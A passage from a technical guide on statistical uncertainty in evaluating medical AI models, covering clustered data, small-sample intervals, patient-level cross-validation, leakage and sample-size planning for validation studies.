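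*Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends running the wild cluster bootstrap almost routinely, at least to check that it agrees with the simpler methods. But reversing signs treats a patient 65 points below the average as no more likely than one 65 points above, which is impossible when the average is 85%. *Network Cluster-Robust Inference* (2021) points out that the theory for a small, fixed number of clusters requires the clusters to be similar. According to *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), the reliability of cluster-robust methods depends mainly on how many clusters there are and how alike they are. The paper proposes new variants of the wild bootstrap because the existing ones all use the standard robust variance.

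*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the usual cluster-robust inference can fail even with an unlimited number of clusters if the cluster totals are so prone to extreme values that their variance is infinite. A dataset in which one woman contributes 75% of the relevant beats has a similar problem, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because patients have a finite number of heartbeats.

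### Scoring each patient once

Another remedy is to give each patient a yes-or-no result, such as whether the model found every lesion. The variance of a proportion follows from the proportion itself, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate the spread between patients separately. The Wilson interval for a proportion p among K patients, with z = 1.96, is:

[p + z²/(2K) ± z√(p(1 − p)/K + z²/(4K²))] / (1 + z²/K)

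The model found at least one lesion in 6 of 6 patients (interval 61% to 100%), at least 80% of the lesions in 5 of 6 (44% to 97%), and every lesion in 2 of 6 (10% to 70%). These intervals are wide, but they don't depend on how similar a patient's lesions are, and they always stay between 0% and 100%.

The proportion of patients who meet a rule such as "at least 80% of lesions detected" measures something different from the pooled sensitivity. The rule also discards information, since it treats a patient at 20% the same as one at 79%. The analyst should choose the rule before seeing the results, because with six patients a small change in the threshold can move the proportion by 17 percentage points.

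### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model treats each patient's sensitivity as a draw from a population and combines the data with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed beforehand. The prior can cover both the average sensitivity and the spread between patients. It adds information, which helps when there are few patients, but the result then depends on the prior.

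A simplified version shows how much. Assume that patients' sensitivities are normally distributed, as a rough approximation. The six patients have an average of 81% and a standard deviation of 31 points. With the standard uninformative prior, the Bayesian interval is the same as the t interval, 81% ± 32 points. Suppose instead that the analyst has a prior for the spread with the weight of ten further patients:

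| Prior for the spread between patients | Half-width of 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | 32 |
| Standard deviation of about 30 points | 26 |
| Standard deviation of about 10 points | 17 |

Every row uses the same data. An analyst who expects patients to be similar gets an interval about half as wide, even though the six patients differed greatly. In practice, analysts would use a logistic model, which keeps the sensitivity between 0% and 100%, but the prior for the spread matters there too.

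An informative prior is reasonable if it comes from evidence, such as a large study of the same model at another hospital. The analyst should state the prior in advance and show how the interval changes under a more pessimistic one. If the interval depends mostly on the prior, the study has added little information.

### When the model makes no mistakes

If no patient has an error, the bootstrap, the robust variance and the jackknife all give a zero-width interval, but an exact bound exists for this case.

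Let q be the true share of patients in whom the model fails, with "failure" defined in advance. The chance that K patients include no failure is (1 − q)ᴷ. The largest q that is still plausible at the 95% level makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

If a model has no failures in 20 patients, the upper bound q on its failure rate is 13.9%. A model that fails in about one patient in seven would still have about a 5% chance of no failures among 20 patients. The bound is 39% for 6 patients, 26% for 10 and 9.5% for 30, and it takes 59 patients to bring it below 5%. For larger samples, 3 divided by the number of patients is a good approximation. These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit for 20 patients is 17%.

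The formula does not include the number of images. If the 20 patients have 100 images each and the model gets all 2,000 right, the naive bound on the error rate is 0.15%. That is a reasonable estimate for new images of these 20 people. But if the model gets every image wrong for one patient in seven, its error rate across all patients is about 14%, and collecting more images of the patients it handles well would not uncover this.

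A prior can also lower this bound. With a uniform prior for the failure rate, 20 patients without a failure give a Bayesian upper limit of 13.3%. With a prior whose mean failure rate is about 5%, the limit can drop to 7.4%. Using this prior instead of the uniform one is equivalent to adding 18 untested patients and assuming that none had a failure.

### How the methods perform on medical images

André and colleagues ran the largest comparison of interval methods for medical imaging, with 19 models on each of 24 tasks. Twelve tasks involved segmenting structures such as brain tumours, livers and blood vessels, and twelve involved classifying images such as eye photographs, skin lesions and X-rays. They simulated test sets for which the true performance was known. These sets had between 10 and 250 cases, and up to 5,000 for some classification metrics.

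For the mean Dice score with 10 cases, the t interval had a median coverage of 92.5%, compared with 88% to 89% for the bootstrap methods. If Dice scores were normally distributed, the t interval would have 95% coverage and the simple percentile bootstrap about 90%. Both fell somewhat short, probably because Dice scores are skewed. The advantage of the t interval mostly disappeared by 50 cases.

For accuracy with 10 cases, the Wilson interval had coverage close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for the BCa bootstrap. The difference was small with 25 or more cases. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities like the bound for perfect results, had higher coverage than necessary. With 10 cases, intervals were too wide to be informative even when their coverage was good, typically about 50 points for a classification metric and 20 points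 for a segmentation metric.

The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap, the default in the Python library SciPy, adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness. It worked well for means, often better than the percentile bootstrap in small samples, but it failed badly for medians, where its coverage got worse as the sample grew. The adjustment relies on recalculating the statistic with each case left out in turn. A median recalculated this way can take at most three different values, which is too few to estimate skewness. The "basic" bootstrap, which mirrors the percentiles around the estimate, was almost always the worst of the three bootstrap methods. The percentile method was the most dependable overall.

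The number of cases needed for 92.5% coverage also depended on the metric. The typical mean Dice score needed about 25, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) about 50, and the average distance between the model's outline and the expert's about 75. Distances have no upper limit, so a few terrible outlines heavily skew their distribution.

Some methods guarantee at least 95% coverage at any sample size. The simplest, based on Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1, and gives an interval with half-width 1.36/√K. In the study, this interval was typically more than three times as wide as the t interval. For the patient average of A to F, it would be 81% ± 55 points, so not much can be concluded from six patients without further assumptions.

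One of the two causes of most of the severe failures was that, in segmentation, coverage was poor when a few cases scored much worse than the rest. A small sample may miss these cases, which makes the interval too narrow, or include too many of them. Intervals for the median had good coverage on the same data, but the median largely ignores the patients in whom the model fails, who may be the ones a clinician most needs to know about.

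In classification, rare classes were the main cause of low coverage. With 50 cases and the percentile bootstrap, the 15 worst results for accuracy all came from datasets with unequal class sizes. In one skin-lesion dataset, 98% of the images belonged to one class. For seven models with 98% accuracy on this dataset, the intervals had a coverage of only 57% to 69%. A model with that accuracy makes no errors on about 36% of test sets with 50 cases, and the bootstrap interval then has zero width. For balanced accuracy, 18 of the 23 worst results came from datasets with unequal class sizes, and the lowest coverage was 8%.

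André and colleagues assumed that all cases were independent and left the question of several images per patient for a separate study. Their results for 10 cases therefore apply to 10 patients with one score each. An analyst with several images per patient can average each patient's Dice scores into a single score.

### Clustered data with 25 patients

In the appendix of *Beyond Point Estimates*, the researchers repeated their simulation of clustered data with 25 clusters, which they describe as a very limited number. When half the objects were diseased, the cluster-robust intervals had coverage of about 92% to 94%. When 20% were diseased and the correlation was shared by the whole cluster, coverage dropped to between 85% and 87% for sensitivity, positive predictive value, F1 and MCC. It stayed at 92% to 93% for accuracy and specificity, which depend mostly on the healthy objects.

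These are the results for the F1 score when the shared correlation was strong:

| Clusters | 50% diseased | 20% diseased | 1% diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.5% | 85.7% | 41.1% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 91.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 94.2% | 69.8% |
| 200 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 80.2% |

The model's sensitivity and specificity were both 70% in the first column, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. With 1% diseased, even 200 clusters were not enough. About 50 of the roughly 5,000 objects in 25 clusters would be diseased, but a strong shared correlation concentrates them in a few clusters, so the F1 score depends on very few patients. The estimated standard error averaged 5.0 points, while the F1 scores varied by 12.5 points between simulated studies. When the correlation faded with distance instead, coverage in the same setting with 25 clusters was 91.6%.

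These intervals used the 1.96 multiplier and omitted the factor K/(K − 1). Correcting both would widen them by about 7% with 25 clusters. That should fix most of the shortfall when half the objects are diseased, but it is far too little when the estimated standard error is less than half the true value. The researchers suggest stricter significance thresholds for such small studies. They know of no general exact method for metrics like these when the dependence within clusters can take any form.

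### When to show the patients and give no interval

With five patients or fewer, an interval for a pooled or patient-averaged figure is not worth reporting. The sign-flipping method can't exclude any value at that size, and any narrower interval depends on assumptions that five patients can't test. A small table can report the results in full, with one row per patient showing the number of objects and the number the model got right.

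With about 6 to 10 patients, the table should still be the main result. For patients A to F, the lower limits from methods that allow for clustering ranged from 20% to 64%, so the limit depends heavily on the choice of method, and there are too few patients to tell which method is right. An analyst who needs an interval can give one for a patient-level outcome, or the exact bound if there were no failures. With about 10 to 30 patients, a t interval on patient-level scores is reasonable if the analyst also reports the leave-one-out range. If removing one patient moves the estimate outside the interval or makes the estimate impossible to compute, the analyst should leave the interval out.

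These thresholds apply to the number of patients who contribute to the metric. A study of 40 patients, 4 of whom have the disease, can therefore report an interval for specificity, but for sensitivity it should list the 4 patients individually.

The same applies to hospitals. Among cleared devices with a stated number of test sites, the typical one was tested at four. Four hospitals give only 35 distinct resamples, however many patients each one has. *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that using the largest possible clusters can be dangerous when there are few of them, because the standard errors are then often too small. It describes a more cautious rule of computing the standard error at both the finer and the coarser level of clustering and using the larger one. Four hospitals are too few to trust either standard error for a claim about new hospitals, so the study should show each hospital's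 result separately.

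## Cross-validation when there is no separate validation set

The methods so far assume that the developers set some patients aside for testing, which is hard to do with only 40 patients. If a team holds out a fifth of them, it tests the model on eight people, perhaps two of them with the disease, and trains it on only 32. Cross-validation uses every patient for both training and testing, in different rounds. The resulting performance estimate is easy to bias, and a valid interval around it is hard to calculate.

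### Splitting by patient

Suppose the 40 patients have 25 images each. Grouped k-fold cross-validation with five folds works like this:

1. Assign the patients at random to five folds of eight. All of a patient's images go into that patient's fold.
2. Train a model from scratch on the 32 patients in folds 2 to 5.
3. Run it on the eight patients in fold 1 and store the results with the patient identifiers.
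4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other folds held out. Every patient then has results from a model that never trained on them.
5. Compute the metric, either from all the stored results together or in each fold and then averaged.

Leave-one-patient-out cross-validation is the same procedure with 40 folds of one patient. Each model trains on 39 patients, almost as many as the final model will. But the team has to train 40 models, and one patient is often not enough to compute a metric, since sensitivity, for example, can't be computed from a healthy patient. The team must then pool results across folds. That works for accuracy, but a pooled AUC compares scores from 40 models, and those scores may not be on the same scale.

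Baygin and colleagues warn against confusing leave-one-patient-out cross-validation with ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation, which withholds a single image and leaves the patient's other 24 in the training set. The two methods are the same only when each patient has one image.

Diseased patients should be spread as evenly as possible over the folds. With four diseased patients and five folds, at least one fold will have none.

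### What goes wrong when the split ignores patients

Many programs randomly split the 1,000 images into five folds without using the patient identifiers. For any test image, about 19 of the same patient's other 24 images are then in the training set. A model that learns to recognise the patient can reuse the diagnosis from those training images.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate this with four imaginary people whose walking speed is used to predict whether they have Parkinson's disease. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide here, so a model tested on a person it has never seen is right about half the time. But if each person has ten recordings at the same speed and the split ignores identity, the model reaches 100% accuracy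 because it can match each test recording to others from the same person. For example, when it is tested on one recording at 0.4 metres per second, the training set contains that person's other nine, labelled "healthy".

They then measured the effect on 10,299 smartphone recordings of 30 people doing everyday activities, the same kind of data that *Beyond Point Estimates* reanalysed. They trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) to identify the activity in each 2.56-second recording. When they split the data by recording, the error rate was about 2%, whether they used two people or all 30. When they split it by person, the error rate was 27% with two people and two folds, 9% with 30 people and two folds, and about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds. Splitting by recording therefore understated the error at least threefold for people not in the training data.

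Nobody knows the true error in real data, so Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients and tested each trained model on ten simulated people whom the cross-validation had not used. Splitting by person gave estimates close to the true error, while splitting by recording gave estimates far below it. This underestimate was largest with the fewest people, because a model can tell four individuals apart more easily than 32.

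Splitting the data by image rather than by patient biases the performance estimate upwards. Having few patients adds variance, so the estimate may be too high in one study and too low in another. Splitting by patient removes the bias but not the variance.

This mistake was common when Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors. In 28 of them (45%), the data had been split by recording. The median error rate was 5.6% in those papers and 13% in the papers that split by person. The two groups of papers tackled different problems, so the experiment is better evidence of the size of the bias than this comparison.

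*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) includes reviewers' objections to the remedy and the original team's reply. Max Little, a mathematician, argued that recordings from one person can be statistically independent even if they cluster around that person's typical values. In one dataset he examined, successive recordings from the same person had an average correlation of 0.06. Little reasoned that if the data are independent draws from a fixed mixture of people, a random split is valid, and a split by person makes the training and test data differ artificially.

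That holds if future recordings come from the people already in the study. A clinic's next patient is not one of them, so in use the model will face the difference between training and test data that Little calls artificial. Two of Little's other points are stronger. A model trained on very few people may do badly on a new one because it has seen too little variety, so not all of the gap between 2% and 27% is due to leakage. Splitting by patient also doesn't prevent other shortcuts. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the sick ones, a model can score well by detecting age. Little suggests running both kinds of split and treating a large difference between their results as a warning that the model is recognising people.

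Information can also leak through choices the team makes before the split. If it picks the 20 most predictive image features using all 40 patients, every test patient has already influenced the model. Using all patients to normalise the data or to choose settings such as the decision threshold causes the same problem. Baygin and colleagues require every step that learns from data to run inside the training folds. To choose settings, a team can run a second, inner cross-validation within each training set, also split by patient, and use the outer test fold only for the final score. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, this takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 model fits.

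### The figure describes a recipe

After cross-validation, the team usually trains a final model on all 40 patients. The published performance figure comes from the five cross-validation models, which nobody will use. Each was trained on only 32 patients, so the figure tends to slightly underestimate the final model's performance.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates the average error of the models that the same training procedure would produce from other datasets of the same size, rather than the error of the model trained on this particular dataset. In this setting, given the patients' input data, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the final model's true error. If many teams had patients with the same inputs but different outcomes, the teams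 with better cross-validated scores would not tend to have better models.

The proof covers only that case, but earlier researchers noticed the same weak relationship in other settings. A cross-validated score of 85% is therefore evidence about the training procedure rather than the particular model a hospital would buy.

### How unstable the estimate is

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) was an early warning about small samples for researchers who predict diagnoses or mental states from brain scans. Varoquaux simulated two groups of cases that a simple classifier could separate with 75% accuracy, cross-validated the classifier on samples of different sizes, and compared the results with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. The typical errors below come from these simulations and from experiments on real brain scans. The last column shows the error that would remain if each prediction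 had an independent 75% chance of being correct.

| Samples | Error of cross-validated accuracy (points) | Error from the binomial law alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 | about ±13 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±7 |
| 300 | ±6 | ±4 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | ±2 |

These ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a 95% interval would be about a fifth wider. At 100 samples the variance is roughly twice what the binomial law predicts. The binomial law leaves out the variation from training on small and different sets of cases, and it assumes that the cases are independent. In brain imaging a "sample" is often one of many trials from the same person, which can make the errors even larger.

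Varoquaux found a median sample size of 89 across 642 brain-imaging studies. Most of the studies were therefore too small to distinguish an accuracy of 70% from one of 80%. Smaller studies also tended to report higher accuracies. Selective publication could explain this, but so could the more varied patients in large studies, who are harder to classify.

Unstable cross-validation estimates become optimistically biased when a team tries several methods and reports the best score. Varoquaux took brain scans of one person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that no method should have beaten 50% accuracy. Almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and preprocessing scored between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions. On subsets of four sessions, the best reached 71%.

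*Classification performance bias between training and test sets* (Hou, Lo and colleagues, 2023) found similar swings in mammogram data from far more patients. The study included 700 women with ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early breast cancer, and tried to predict which of them would turn out at surgery to have invasive cancer, as 114 did. The researchers repeatedly shuffled the women into 400 for training and 300 for testing. With a regression model based on radiomics (numerical measurements of shape and texture taken from the images), the test AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 depending on the split, so the same method applied to the same women could have looked nearly useless or promising.

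These swings are about as large as chance alone would produce. Each test set contained 49 women with invasive cancer, and for an AUC of 0.66 the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.75. Splits with a high cross-validated AUC in the training set tended to have a low test AUC, because the pool of 700 women was fixed and a training set with more of the easy cases left more of the hard ones for testing. An unusually good test score can therefore indicate a lucky split. Hou and colleagues began the study because an earlier model of theirs had done better in testing than in training.

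Cross-validating on all the available women reduced the variation, but the median result stabilized only above about 500 cases. Even 700 cases is a large number for this field, and the hospital system took almost nine years to collect them.

### Why the folds cannot measure the uncertainty

Papers often report a cross-validated result as "0.82 ± 0.06", where 0.06 is the standard deviation across ten folds. Dividing by √10 gives 0.019, which underestimates the standard error because the models share most of their training data and their scores are correlated. Each test patient also helps to train the other nine models, so an unusual patient affects nearly all of the scores.

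The design effect applies to fold scores as it does to images. If each score has variance s² and any two have correlation r, the variance of the average over K folds is s²/K × [1 + (K − 1)r]. Variation shared by all the folds also does not affect their spread, so the observed variance between folds is on average only s²(1 − r). With ten folds, the usual calculation gives a standard error that is 69% of the true one when r = 0.1 and 43% when r = 0.3. In Varoquaux's simulations, this ratio was 0.7 in the best case.

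Estimating r would solve this, but Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that a single run does not contain the necessary information. Let n patients contribute one error each, with m patients per fold. Let σ² be the variance of one error, ω the covariance between two patients in the same fold, and γ the covariance between two patients in different folds. Then:

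Variance of the average = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

An unbiased estimator has to use products of pairs of errors. The analyst can average the squared errors, the products within folds and the products between folds. Their expected values are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the unknown true average error. To reproduce the formula, the analyst must weight these averages by 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1, but μ² cancels only if the weights add up to 0. Therefore, no estimator is unbiased for every kind of data. The theorem also covers leave-one-out cross-validation.

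An estimator can still be good under extra assumptions, and the terms it neglects are sometimes small. In simulations by Bengio and Grandvalet, γ mattered mostly in small samples when the data were well behaved. When 5% of the cases were outliers, γ remained as important as σ² even in large samples. Medical data with a few very unusual patients are more like the data with outliers.

Treating each tested patient as independent does not avoid the problem. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features each, similar to radiomics data, and computed intervals from the spread of the 90 individual errors. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended 10%. Bootstrapping patients from stored cross-validation results without retraining makes the same assumption of independence.

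### What repeating the splits can do

A team can repeat five-fold cross-validation with different random assignments of patients and average the results. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that this works better than most researchers assume. They compared the average over many random splits, each with 20% of the data held out, with the result of a single split. The sample gain is how many times larger the single test set would have to be to give an equally precise result. After 200 splits of simulated data, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression, a stable method, and 15 for a much less stable one. On real data (patches of tissue images, and restaurant and shop reviews), it reached about 11 after 20 splits.

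This is consistent with the 2017 warning, which came from one of the same researchers. With 100 patients and 75% accuracy, a single test on 20 of them has an error of about ±16 percentage points, measured as in the table above. A gain of 5 is equivalent to testing on all 100, which reduces the error to ±7, the binomial figure. Varoquaux's ±10 is higher because it also includes differences in quality between trained models, which Eve and colleagues deliberately subtract. Cross-validation is much better than a single small test set, but it is still imprecise with 100 patients.

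Gains above 5 look impossible at first, since they suggest more test data than the study has. They arise because part of the error belongs to the individual model. If one training run misreads a scan and the next one reads it correctly, averaging over many runs removes that noise. Eve and colleagues give an approximate formula for K splits:

Sample gain ≈ K/[1 + (K − 1)ω]

Here ω is the redundancy, not a covariance. It equals the test fraction multiplied by the correlation between two models' errors on the same cases. With a test fraction of 0.2 and a correlation of one third, the gain approaches 15. If every model fails on the same cases, the correlation is 1 and the gain can't exceed 5. A metal implant or dense tissue will probably make a patient hard for every retrained model, so gains in medical work are likely to be nearer 5. Grouped five-fold cross-validation already tests every patient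 once, so repeating it adds little when the gain is near 5.

Repeating cross-validation with more splits reduces the variance from how the patients are split, but not the variance from which patients were recruited. Extra images of the same patients can't remove that variance either. Eve and colleagues also treated each tissue patch as an independent sample, although many patches come from the same scan, so the gains they found don't carry over directly to clustered data.

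Repeated splitting is still worthwhile, especially for neural networks, whose results vary from run to run. Eve and colleagues suggest estimating the redundancy after three to five splits and stopping if it is high. The estimate needs at least four or five cases in each held-out fold, and here each case should be a patient.

### How often researchers ignore the dependence

Repeating cross-validation becomes harmful when analysts count each repeat as new evidence. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, tested the use of cross-validation to compare two models. They made two copies of a dataset, independently scrambled the same share of labels in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. The two models were equally good on average, so a sound test at the 5% level should have found a significant difference 5% of the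 time.

Across 420 scenarios with 100 to 2,000 samples, the paired t-test on ten fold scores falsely found a significant difference between models about 19% of the time. Repeating the ten-fold procedure 30 times and running the test on all 300 scores raised the rate to 77%, and it approaches 100% as the number of repeats grows. Any two models differ slightly on a finite dataset, and with enough repeats that difference will be significant in a test that assumes independence. DeLong's test, which is valid for a fixed model tested on independent patients, did no better on the dataset where it was tried, with a false positive rate of 21% after one run and 77% after 30.

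Zeng and colleagues then looked for this mistake in journals with an impact factor of at least 15, over the five years to June 2025. Of 1,875 studies that used cross-validation to compare models, 54% did not clearly report any test or interval. They could assess 210 studies in detail, and 204 of these (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds. This share did not vary detectably with the year, the scientific field, the journal's policies or whether the study shared its data and code.

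Findings in this 97% may still be correct. A large difference between models would remain significant under a better test, and the dependence does not bias the estimates. But a p-value of 0.03 from one of these tests is weak evidence, and close comparisons are likely to fail more often than the papers imply.

### Corrections, and what they need

The simplest correction comes from Nadeau and Bengio, who proposed it in 2003. It assumes that the correlation between two fold scores equals the share of the data in each test fold. Substituting that value into the formulas above gives:

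Standard error = S × √(1/J + n_test/n_train)

S is the standard deviation of the J scores, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of patients in each test and training set. With ten folds and S = 6 points, the corrected formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 1.9 from the usual formula. With 300 scores from 30 repeats, the usual formula gives 0.35, while the corrected one gives 2.0 and would not fall below that however many repeats were added.

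The assumed correlation is a guess, and by the theorem, one run of cross-validation can't check it. In one set of simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the corrected test had too many false positives in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% with ten. In a second set, the test performed well. None of the simulations used fewer than 100 samples. With 20 patients, one unusual patient can distort most of the trained models at once, so the true correlation may be well above the assumed one. S is also a rough estimate with so few patients.

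Bates and colleagues instead estimate how wrong cross-validation is on the data at hand. Their nested cross-validation, which is different from the procedure of the same name for choosing settings, holds out one fold, runs a complete cross-validation on the rest, and compares the resulting error estimate with the error on the held-out fold. The squared difference includes both the error of cross-validation and the noise in the held-out fold, so the method estimates that noise and subtracts it. Averaging over all folds and many random partitions gives an estimate of how far a cross-validated figure typically is from the true error. Confidence intervals based on this estimate had roughly the right coverage in many examples where the usual intervals failed.

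Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation, because each partition requires dozens of model fits. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) offers a faster calculation for one family of models, but teams training large neural networks have no such shortcut. The method also needs independent observations, so all of a patient's data must stay in the same fold. With 20 patients and ten folds, each held-out fold has two patients, and the method has to estimate the noise in that fold's result from two numbers. It then subtracts one such rough quantity from another, and the result can even be negative.

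Zeng and colleagues propose a third approach for comparing models, called SHARP. It randomly splits the patients into two halves and cross-validates within each. The halves share no patients, so their results are independent, and repeating the process with new halves lets the analyst estimate both the variance and the correlation. SHARP's 95% intervals covered the true difference 96% of the time. But with 40 patients and five folds, each model would train on only 16 patients, and the recipe that does better with 16 may not do better with 40. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest the Nadeau–Bengio correction for small samples, despite its assumption.

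None of these methods works reliably with 20 or 30 patients. A team with so few can still split the data by patient, repeat the splits a few times, average the results for each patient, and compute a patient-level interval with the small-sample corrections already described. The team should treat the width of that interval as a minimum, because the calculation ignores the dependence between patients tested in different folds.

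## How many patients are needed to estimate performance or to compare two models

The formula for the width of an interval can also be solved for the number of patients, so a team that knows how precise its estimate has to be can calculate how many patients it needs. A team buying or reusing a dataset of fixed size can use the formula to calculate the precision and decide whether the study is worth doing.

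### From a target width to a number of patients

With one image per patient, an interval that extends h either side of the estimate requires n₀ patients:

n₀ = 1.96² × σ²/h²

Here σ² is the variance of a single result. For an accuracy of 90% it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a half-width of 5 points gives n₀ = 138.3, so the team needs 139 patients. If each patient contributes m images, the design effect multiplies the variance, and the team needs n₀ × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] images. Dividing by m gives the number of patients:

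K = n₀ × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m = n₀ × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

With ρ = 0.3, the results are:

| Images per patient | Patients needed | Total images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 139 |
| 10 | 52 | 520 |
| 100 | 43 | 4,300 |
| Unlimited | 42 | |

The second form of the formula shows that K can't fall below ρn₀, which is 42 patients here. A hospital with 40 suitable patients will not reach a half-width of 5 points, no matter how many images it labels.

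If recruiting a patient costs c times as much as labelling an image, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to label m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) images per patient. For c = 100 and ρ = 0.3, that is about 15 images from each of 48 patients, which costs as much as labelling 5,520 images. Reaching the same precision costs as much as labelling 8,600 images with 43 patients and 100 images each, and about 14,000 with 139 patients and one image each.

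Several things push the number up:

- **Few patients.** Using the t multiplier instead of 1.96 raises 52 patients to 54 and 43 to 45.
- **Unequal numbers of images.** For a pooled estimate, m′ replaces m inside the design effect, and the division is by the average number of images. If patients have 10 images on average with a standard deviation of 10, m′ is 20 and the team needs 93 patients instead of 52.
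- **A wrong guess about accuracy.** If the true accuracy is 85%, σ² is larger and 52 becomes 73.
- **Rare disease.** For sensitivity, K counts only diseased patients. If one patient in five has the disease, finding 52 of them means recruiting about 260.

### How much a pilot reveals about ρ

A team can estimate ρ by running the model on a few patients and applying the estimator given earlier, and it should also compute an interval for ρ. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* computes an interval for its own correlation by resampling patients and keeping each patient's slides together.

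The interval is usually wide. The standard formula for normally distributed results gives a rough idea of how wide, although right-or-wrong results are less well behaved. Suppose the pilot estimate is 0.3:

| Pilot | 95% interval for ρ | Patients needed with 10 images each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 patients, 20 images each | 0.15 to 0.6 | 33 to 89 |
| 10 patients, 200 images each | 0.17 to 0.59 | 36 to 88 |
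| 30 patients, 20 images each | 0.2 to 0.45 | 39 to 70 |

Collecting ten times as many images per patient hardly narrows the interval, because ρ depends on how much patients differ and the pilot has only ten patients. A pilot with 30 patients is more useful, but that is already more than half of the 52 patients the team was trying to plan for.

A team can also skip ρ and scale up the pilot's standard error, since that error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients:

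K = K_pilot × (pilot standard error/target standard error)²

For patients A to F, the pooled sensitivity had a standard error of 0.107. A half-width of 5 points requires a standard error of 0.0255, so the formula gives about 106 patients. If patient C had not been in the pilot, the remaining five would have had a pooled sensitivity of 94% and a standard error of 0.017, and the formula would have given 3 patients.

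*Beyond Point Estimates* uses this kind of scaling in a formula for the number of clusters needed to test whether a model beats a benchmark. A one-sided test at the 5% level has a 90% chance of success if the true gap is 2.93 standard errors (1.645 + 1.282). The formula worked well in simulations: it gave 98 clusters as the number needed to show that an F1 score exceeded 0.80, and 90.3% of simulated studies of that size succeeded. However, the variance estimates used in the formula came from a simulated pilot of 2,000 clusters, which the researchers used only to check the formula.

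For the smartphone test described earlier, the researchers used a pilot of three people, which gave an F1 score of 0.786. Based on the pilot, the formula gave a sample size of 23 people to show that the model beat the benchmark of 0.755. The final score was only 0.774, and its standard error was about twice what the pilot's variance had implied. If 0.774 is the true score, a study would need roughly 240 people to have a 90% chance of showing that the model beats the benchmark.

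Baygin and colleagues point out that ρ is rarely known precisely and can differ between people. A team without a reliable estimate of ρ can plan for n₀ patients, 139 in the example, which is enough even if all of a patient's results are identical. Extra images per patient will then make the interval narrower than planned.

### Models that predict a risk

Many clinical models output a probability, such as a 30% risk that a patient will deteriorate in hospital. Such a model can rank patients well and still give probabilities that are too high or too low, so a validation study should also check calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, BMJ, 2024) gives the current guidance on sample size for these studies.

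For years, researchers testing a prediction model aimed for at least 100 patients with the event the model predicts and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found simulation-based calculations more reliable than such rules of thumb. A study's precision depends on more than the number of events, including how widely the predicted risks are spread.

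For a yes-or-no outcome, Riley and colleagues calculate a sample size for each of four measures and take the largest. Their example is a model that predicts whether adults admitted with Covid-19 will deteriorate, which 43% do:

| Measure | What it describes | Target interval width | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | Whether the model predicts the right number of events overall | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
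| Calibration slope | Whether the predictions are too extreme (below 1) or not extreme enough (above 1) | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| c-statistic (the AUC) | How well the model ranks patients | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit at a 30% threshold | Whether treating patients above that risk does more good than harm | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients, about four times the 233 that the 100-event rule implies. In the researchers' simulated calibration curves, the observed risk at a given predicted risk typically varied by 20 to 25 percentage points between studies with 100 events, and by 5 to 15 points between studies with 949 patients. Narrowing the target for the slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would require 2,137 patients, which the researchers consider hard to justify for a small improvement in the curves.

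The number of events a study needs also varies. With the standard error formula in the guidance and the same c-statistic of 0.77, a study of a condition that affects 5% of patients would need about 1,780 patients but only 89 events.

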